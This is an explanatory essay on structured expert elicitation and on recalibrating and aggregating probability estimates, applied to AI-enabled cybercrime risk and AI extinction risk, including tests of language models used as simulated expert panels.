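
The IDEA protocol targets overconfidence, misread questions and the pressure to agree with a group. The name stands for the four stages of a session:

1. **Investigate.** Experts study the question, clear up what it means and privately write down their first answers.
2. **Discuss.** They see how their answers compare with the others' and examine one another's evidence with a facilitator. They don't have to agree.
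3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second and final answer.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the final answers mathematically.

To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Hemming and colleagues put the extremes first so that experts consider reasons for unusual values before they settle on a number. They usually limit the confidence to between 50% and 100%, because an expert who is only 30% confident in a range is saying that the true value probably lies outside it. If an expert gives ten ranges with 70% confidence in each, about seven should contain the true value.

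The protocol omits the fourth question when experts are estimating the probability of a single event. An expert who says 5% has already stated a degree of belief, and it is hard to say what confidence in that belief would mean. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* uses the other three questions to elicit the probability that a social science claim will replicate. These questions would also suit estimates of extinction risk, although no later result could show whether a range of 0.1% to 20% had contained the true probability.

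Hemming and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the protocol, report good evidence for several of its parts. Asking the four questions reduced overconfidence, and adding a discussion to the standard Delphi process made answers more accurate. They and other researchers tested the whole protocol in the US intelligence forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and a panel then needs two to six weeks to answer no more than 20 to 30 questions. In face-to-face sessions, experts should answer at most 15 to 20 questions a day.

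### Two panels on AI and cybercrime

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot that applied the protocol to AI in a two-hour online workshop. Experts estimated the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company would succeed in creating malware with help from an AI model. The organisers told them the chance was 25% without such help, and described the model's ability by naming the hardest of five hacking puzzles it could solve. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these puzzles.

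Of 20 invited experts, 11 accepted and seven completed the workshop. The researchers excluded two of the seven who had misunderstood the question. The remaining five estimated that AI models available at the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

The experts worked in two groups, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. On the first puzzle, one expert initially answered 75%, while the others answered between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, that expert answered 30%. On the fourth puzzle, discussion had a different effect:

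| Group | First answers | Answers after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A thought a model this capable would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought real malware development was much messier than solving isolated puzzles. Anyone who saw only one group would have mistaken its narrow spread for near certainty. Organisers can guard against this by running at least two groups and reporting the gap between them.

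Some participants noticed another bias, which was that they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. The experts also made different assumptions about the company's defences, the time the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle once or reliably. Murray and colleagues fixed the last assumption in their later method by specifying that the model solves the task more than nine times out of ten.

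For the next panel, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in estimating the risk from a ransomware attack on small companies. They estimated ten factors, such as the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the damage per attack, at five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates, each with the protocol's four numbers. Over two rounds, that came to about 400 numbers per expert, along with written reasons. Murray and colleagues say such a model can take up to a month of part-time work.

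Experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%.

The ranges weren't always a reliable guide to uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range, so Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between that distance and the width of the range for each expert. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert's value for a world with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another expert gave the same answer at all five levels of ability for one factor. Tired experts might well make such mistakes after dozens of similar questions.

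The combined estimates of total damage were so skewed that their mean was above the 75th percentile. A few very high values therefore strongly influenced the expected loss. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

### Language models as panelists

Because human panels are expensive, researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Murray and colleagues gave the ransomware questions to five simulated experts, all run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

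Lorenz and Fritz tested such panels more thoroughly. In their procedure, a language model plays five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The simulated experts answer and revise as in any Delphi study. Between rounds, another instance of the model summarises their answers.

Lorenz and Fritz's first test used three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panel saw the success rates of various AI agents and predicted a hidden one. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. They were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the mean of the other agents. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell sharply, and on two benchmarks it became negative. The panels had evidently relied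 on knowledge about the named systems.

They also compared simulated panels with three human panels. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from human Group A by an average of five percentage points, while Groups A and B differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement with Group A doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was accurate, since Group B may have been right. For sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120.

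Simulated panels understate their uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true benchmark score in only 39% to 80% of cases. On the ransomware questions, simulated experts run on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and 0.5 after seeing the summary, while the same expert run on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five simulated experts on one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five. Lorenz and Fritz consider disagreement between models a better sign of uncertainty than the panel's final spread.

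None of these tests involved probabilities as small as many estimates of extinction risk. Language models were also trained on the published surveys, so their answers about extinction may only repeat those surveys, as Kauk's results suggested.

Simulated panels may be more useful for finding faults in a questionnaire. The ransomware instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question asked for the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. A survey team could use simulated panels to look for such misreadings before surveying hundreds of AI researchers.

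### A specimen questionnaire

The questionnaire below combines the better-supported features. "Untested" means no known study has measured the feature's effect on AI experts' estimates of extinction risk.

| Part | What the respondent sees | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | "What is the probability that AI will cause the death of all humans by the end of 2050? Include accidents and deliberate use. You may use decimals, such as 0.003%." | XPT participants answered similar questions with fixed dates |
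| 2. Range | "Give the lowest probability you find plausible, then the highest, then your best estimate." | Untested, though the ransomware panel gave ranges |
| 3. Small answers | An enlarged scale from 0 to 1%, shown only if the best estimate is below 1% | Untested |
| 4. Meaning | "Is this number a good estimate, or do you have no idea?" | Untested |
| 5. Restatement | "Your 2% equals 1 in 50, or a 98% chance that it doesn't happen. Would you like to change it?" | Untested |
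| 6. Steps | Three conditional questions and one about all other routes, followed by the calculated total | Untested |
| 7. Reference events | "Is extinction by AI more or less likely than each of these events?" (random half only) | Untested |
| 8. Discussion | Other respondents' anonymous answers and reasons, a moderated discussion, then a private final answer | XPT participants and both cyber panels discussed and revised; effect on accuracy unknown |

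The three conditional questions in part 6 could cover the chance that AI will match people at nearly every task by 2045, the chance that it will then cause a catastrophe killing at least a billion people, and the chance that nobody will survive such a catastrophe. Suppose the respondent whose best estimate was 2% answers 50%, 10% and 4%, and adds 0.01% for all other routes. Her total is 0.21%, about a tenth of her direct answer.

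If a respondent's direct estimate of 2% conflicts with the figure implied by her estimates for each step, the survey team should let her resolve the conflict herself. She may realise that she picked 2% only because it sounded small, or that her 4% for the last step is far too low. If she can't reconcile the two figures, the team should record both. It should also ask a random half of the respondents the step questions first, because either answer could anchor the other.

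The parts answered in private might take 20 minutes, and many busy researchers would give up, so the team could give most of its sample only part 1 and randomly assign a few hundred people to the full version. If the typical answer in the full version were 0.5% instead of 5%, the estimate would depend heavily on how the survey asked for it. The team would then need to vary the parts separately to find out which one changed people's answers.

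## Correcting stated probabilities after they are collected

An analyst can try to correct the estimates that thousands of researchers have already given, which a better questionnaire can't improve, by applying a formula to them. This is called recalibration when it is meant to bring stated probabilities closer to frequencies. It requires no more work from the experts, but the analyst has to find the right formula.

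### Learning the formula from resolved questions

The best source is the forecaster's own record. Consider again the invented forecaster whose events happened 20% of the time when she said 10%, and 60% of the time when she said 80%. A line through those two points in log odds is

log odds of the frequency = −0.29 + 0.5 × log odds of the stated probability

If she now says 5%, her log odds are −2.94, and the line adjusts them to −1.76, or about 15%. Her record is a reason to raise her small probabilities, though another forecaster's could justify lowering theirs.

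The method assumes that new questions resemble the old ones. None of this forecaster's 50 forecasts was below 10%, so even the correction to 5% is an extrapolation. With so few outcomes, the line may also reflect luck, so analysts should test a formula on questions they didn't use to fit it.

### Three averages of five estimates

Most surveys report one number for a whole group, and the choice of average can matter more than any later correction. Suppose five researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Besides the arithmetic mean and the median, an analyst could use the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. (This is the same as averaging the log odds.)

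| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 2.2% |
| The lowest falls to 0.0001% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| The highest rises to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 3.4% |

If the sceptic lowers her estimate by a factor of a hundred, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, while the geometric mean falls by more than half. If she said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others said. Analysts therefore replace zeros with a small number, and the number they choose affects the result.

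The best average depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the five is right and the analyst has no idea which, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean, 13.2%, and she should use that figure to calculate expected deaths. If each expert has carefully weighed different evidence, the geometric mean is more attractive, because someone who says 0.01% may know something the others don't.

The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the analyst averages the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. With the arithmetic mean, the analyst gets 37% if all five researchers update before she averages their probabilities, but 60% if she averages first and then updates. With the geometric mean of odds, she gets 18% in either order.

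In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) compared ways of averaging forecasts on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, giving recent forecasts more weight. Under a logarithmic score, where lower is better, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.370, the median 0.381 and the arithmetic mean 0.392. But 36% of the events happened, so the comparison is a weak guide to risks of 1% or less.

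### Why an average may need extremizing

Extremizing is recalibration that moves probabilities away from the middle, toward 0 or 1. A common formula turns an average p into

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The formula multiplies the log odds by a. If a is 2, an average of 60% becomes 69%, and 5% becomes 0.28%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving a combined forecast away from 50% can help. One reason is that random error pulls the mean toward 50%, but not the median. The other is that forecasters know they are missing information, so they state less extreme probabilities than their own evidence suggests, which affects the median too. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, a person who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60%.

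Baron and colleagues used the first year of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to look for the best value of *a*. They took 80 questions with two possible answers and split the forecasters on each question by how expert they considered themselves.

| Forecasters | Average used | Best a | Brier score without extremizing | Brier score with best a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
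| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both reasons. The median needs less extremizing than the mean because random error doesn't affect it. Experts' estimates need less than other people's, presumably because experts think they are missing less information. The scores improved by 9% to 29%.

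These gains probably overstate the benefit of extremizing somewhat. Baron and colleagues chose each value of a after they knew the outcomes. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing does the most harm on such questions. They mention later data in which the best a was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

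Other results from the same tournaments also support extremizing. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a one-parameter formula for combining forecasts. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, it beat several widely used methods. According to Mellers and colleagues, the Good Judgment Project's best rule was up to 60% more accurate than the simple mean of a control group's forecasts. That rule also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, so extremizing explains only part of the improvement.

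The average of many forecasts can be too cautious even if no individual forecaster made a mistake. As Baron and colleagues stress, a person who allows for what she doesn't know can be perfectly calibrated. A good case for extremizing a survey's average would therefore not be a reason to change any one researcher's 5%.

### Extremizing away from the base rate

The formula above lowers any average that is below 50%, so it seems to support lower estimates of AI risk. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that a forecast should instead move away from the base rate, the probability everyone would give before seeing any specific evidence. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*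 (2015) likewise uses the long-run average to decide the direction of the correction.

Extremizing can raise a small probability if it moves the estimate away from a low base rate instead of away from 50%. Suppose two AI researchers both started at 1%, and each then found independent evidence that raised her estimate to 5%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 5.2. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 5.2 twice and reach 21.5%. An analyst who extremized the researchers' 5% average away from 50%, with a = 2, would square its odds and report 0.28%.

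If both researchers had read the same paper, however, the combined estimate should stay at 5%. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information reduces the need for extremizing and can even justify moving the average back toward the base rate. AI researchers share a lot of information, since they read the same arguments and often know one another's estimates.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows how much the benefit of extremizing depends on the overlap in experts' evidence. If an analyst knows the base rate but not whether k experts have identical or completely independent evidence, no fixed amount of extremizing can guarantee more than 4k/(k + 1)² of the improvement that pooling all the evidence would bring. For ten experts, that is about a third. If each new expert adds less information than the one before, the extremizing factor with the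 best guarantee approaches the square root of 3, or about 1.73, for large groups.

Sevilla applied their method to the Metaculus questions. Extremizing the geometric mean of odds away from 50% improved its score from 0.370 to 0.351, and extremizing it away from the true base rate of 36% improved the score to 0.340. Sevilla notes that he knew the base rate only in hindsight, though it seemed fairly stable over time.

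Extinction by AI has no base rate. In a comment on Sevilla's post, Alex Mennen suggested using estimates from well-calibrated people with little specialised knowledge as the baseline. With the superforecasters' 0.38% from the XPT as the baseline, a factor of 1.73 would raise the AI experts' 3% to 12.5%. With a baseline of 50%, the same factor would lower it to 0.24%. The superforecasters are a poor baseline, though, because they had spent four months discussing the same arguments as the experts.

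### Weighting experts by their performance

An analyst can also listen more to the experts who have done best. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts on questions with known answers, which Cooke (2025) describes in *Wisdom or Madness*:

1. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the quantities of interest. She does the same for calibration questions from her field, whose answers the organisers know or will learn. A panel has on average 11 experts and 14 calibration questions.
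2. Her quantiles create four intervals, which should contain the true values 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
3. The organisers calculate how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to miss these proportions by at least as much as she did.
4. They combine the experts' whole distributions, giving more weight to those who performed better.

With 20 calibration questions, a perfect result would be one true value in each outer interval and nine in each inner one. If an expert had five true values in each of the four intervals, ten would lie outside her 90% ranges instead of the expected two. A calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 times, so this expert would get hardly any weight.

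Combining experts' distributions appears to give much smaller errors than averaging their medians. In 49 panels, the average of the experts' medians was off by a mean of 1,472 times the true value. The median of their combined distributions was off by 3.8 times the true value with equal weights, and by 2.2 times with performance weights.

A few forecasts with very large errors account for most of the figure of 1,472. An error can be very large relative to the true value when the true value is close to zero, and in a related set of 40 panels one averaged forecast was off by eight orders of magnitude. But Cooke found that the mean error kept growing as he added forecasts even when he excluded true values below 0.1. Such errors are "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme values occur often enough to keep the average from stabilizing.

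Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, therefore warns against averaging experts' point forecasts at all. With errors like these, adding experts or making the panel more diverse makes the average worse, but both help when the experts give probability distributions instead of single numbers.

Averaging single-number estimates works well in some fields. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that averaging improves forecasts of growth and inflation, with most of the benefit coming from the first five to ten forecasters. Growth forecasts rarely differ by a factor of a million, so one extreme forecast doesn't dominate the average.

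Cooke's warning is a good reason not to average experts' guesses of how many people an AI accident would kill, or how many years it will take to build some system. It applies less to probabilities of extinction. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so a single probability describes the whole distribution, and combining several such distributions with equal weights gives the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. That mean can't be off by more than 100 percentage points, though it can still be thousands of times too high if the true probability is tiny.

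Performance weights would be useful for AI risk if skill on calibration questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, carried over to questions about extinction. Cooke reports that experts' performance persists, but he compares questions from the same field whose answers people can learn. In the XPT, short-run accuracy had no clear relationship with estimates of long-run risk, so it is unclear whose estimates the weights should favour or whether they would change the result.

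### Undoing compression in a stated 5%

Without a record to learn from, an analyst might borrow a distortion curve from the laboratory and run it backwards. Solving Zhang and Maloney's formula for the true value gives

log odds of the true value = [log odds of the report − (1 − γ) × log odds of the crossover point] / γ

With γ = 0.5 and a crossover of 50%, a stated 5% is corrected to about 0.28%. The log odds of 5% are −2.94 and those of 50% are 0, so the corrected log odds are −2.94/0.5, or about −5.89. If the crossover is 10% instead, the corrected log odds are (−2.94 + 1.10)/0.5, or about −3.69, which is a probability of 2.4%.

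| Assumed curve | Stated 1% becomes | Stated 5% becomes | Stated 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, crossover 50% | 0.01% | 0.28% | 1.2% |
| γ = 0.8, crossover 50% | 0.32% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| γ = 0.5, crossover 10% | 0.09% | 2.4% | 10% |
| γ = 0.5, crossover 1% | 1% | 21.5% | 55% |

When γ is below 1, the formula lowers answers below the crossover and raises answers above it. Nobody has measured γ or the crossover for AI researchers, and depending on the values used for them, the corrected value of a 5% answer ranges from 0.28% to 21.5%, a factor of almost 80.

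When the crossover is 50%, inverting the curve is the same calculation as extremizing with a = 1/γ. However, the exponents near 2 that worked in forecasting tournaments correct averages of forecasts from people who each have only part of the information, so they are not evidence that each person compressed her own belief with a γ of 0.5.

The correction also magnifies small errors in the answer. A rounded answer of 5% could stand for anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, and with γ = 0.5 and a crossover of 50%, the correction turns that range into 0.07% to 0.65%. If random error caused part of the compression, the correction also treats each person's random error as part of their belief and magnifies it.

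### Should estimates of AI extinction be lowered?

Some people who know about these distortions conclude that the published estimates must be too high. Their argument needs four premises:

1. AI experts compress the probabilities they report.
2. A curve measured on other people and other questions applies to them.
3. The curve extends to events that nobody has ever observed.
4. No error in the opposite direction offsets the compression.

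The first premise has decent indirect support. People compressed their answers in many tasks, and AI experts who doubt their own numbers have a reason to hedge. Almost all the AI experts in the XPT also gave probabilities above about 1 in 1,000 for 2100, though a reasonable answer could be one in a million.

But no one has compared AI experts' answers with their beliefs, and the most extreme public estimates don't look compressed. A correction with γ = 0.5 and a crossover of 50% would turn LeCun's "below 0.01%" into a belief below 1 in 100 million, and Yampolskiy's 99.9% into a belief of 99.9999%. It seems more likely that both said roughly what they meant. Less opinionated researchers may compress more, so a single correction for everyone would be wrong. And if an expert hedged while forming her belief, the correction would move her estimate away from what she believes.

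Zhang and Maloney found similar curves in very different tasks, which supports the second premise. It would be surprising if AI researchers' stated probabilities showed none of this distortion.

The correction requires a crossover as well as a similar shape. With γ = 0.5 and the crossover of about four in a million from one group in the study of causes of death, a stated 5% would become 99.9%. That result is absurd, but there is no better reason to use the 50% crossover from experiments with dots. Lowering a 5% estimate requires evidence that the crossover for this question is above 5%. It might be, if researchers hedge toward 50% or toward the 10% often quoted in the press.

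The best argument for the third premise is that when Lichtenstein and colleagues compared words, occupations and causes of death, they found more compression where people had less experience. If that trend continued to extinction, even a γ of 0.5 would be too high, and the true values would be further from the stated ones than 0.5 implies.

Three lists of familiar things are weak evidence for extending a trend to human extinction. Curves that agree between 10% and 90% can disagree at 0.01%, and too few forecasts of rare events have resolved to tell which curve is right. A researcher who calculates her estimate can also make errors that no curve for intuitive judgments describes.

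Defenders of the fourth premise can point out that several other errors seem to raise estimates, as compression does. Extinction by machines is vivid, which may make it seem more likely. Some respondents may answer 50% to mean that they have no idea, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to study it. A downward correction for compression alone might therefore be too small.

The opposing errors are at least as well documented. Correcting for overconfidence would raise a small estimate, as it did for the invented forecaster whose 5% became 15%. Baron and colleagues write that "all the known biases" push toward overconfidence and could reduce or reverse the caution their paper describes. AI experts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve, although that doesn't show how dangerous AI is.

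A stronger correction takes a larger opposing error to cancel. With γ = 0.8 and a crossover of 50%, the correction from 5% to 2.5% roughly halves the odds, so an error that made the original odds half as high as they should be would cancel it. With γ = 0.5, the error would have to make the original odds 19 times too low. A stronger correction also requires more faith in the borrowed curve, so a mild one is easier to believe.

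An analyst who can't decide between the curves could average their results. If she gave equal weight to the table's four corrected values for a stated 5% and to the uncorrected 5%, her probability would be 6.3%. Three of the five values are below 5%, but the one from the curve that crosses at 1% is high enough to bring the average above 5%. Without that curve, the average would be 2.5%. The equal weights are also arbitrary.
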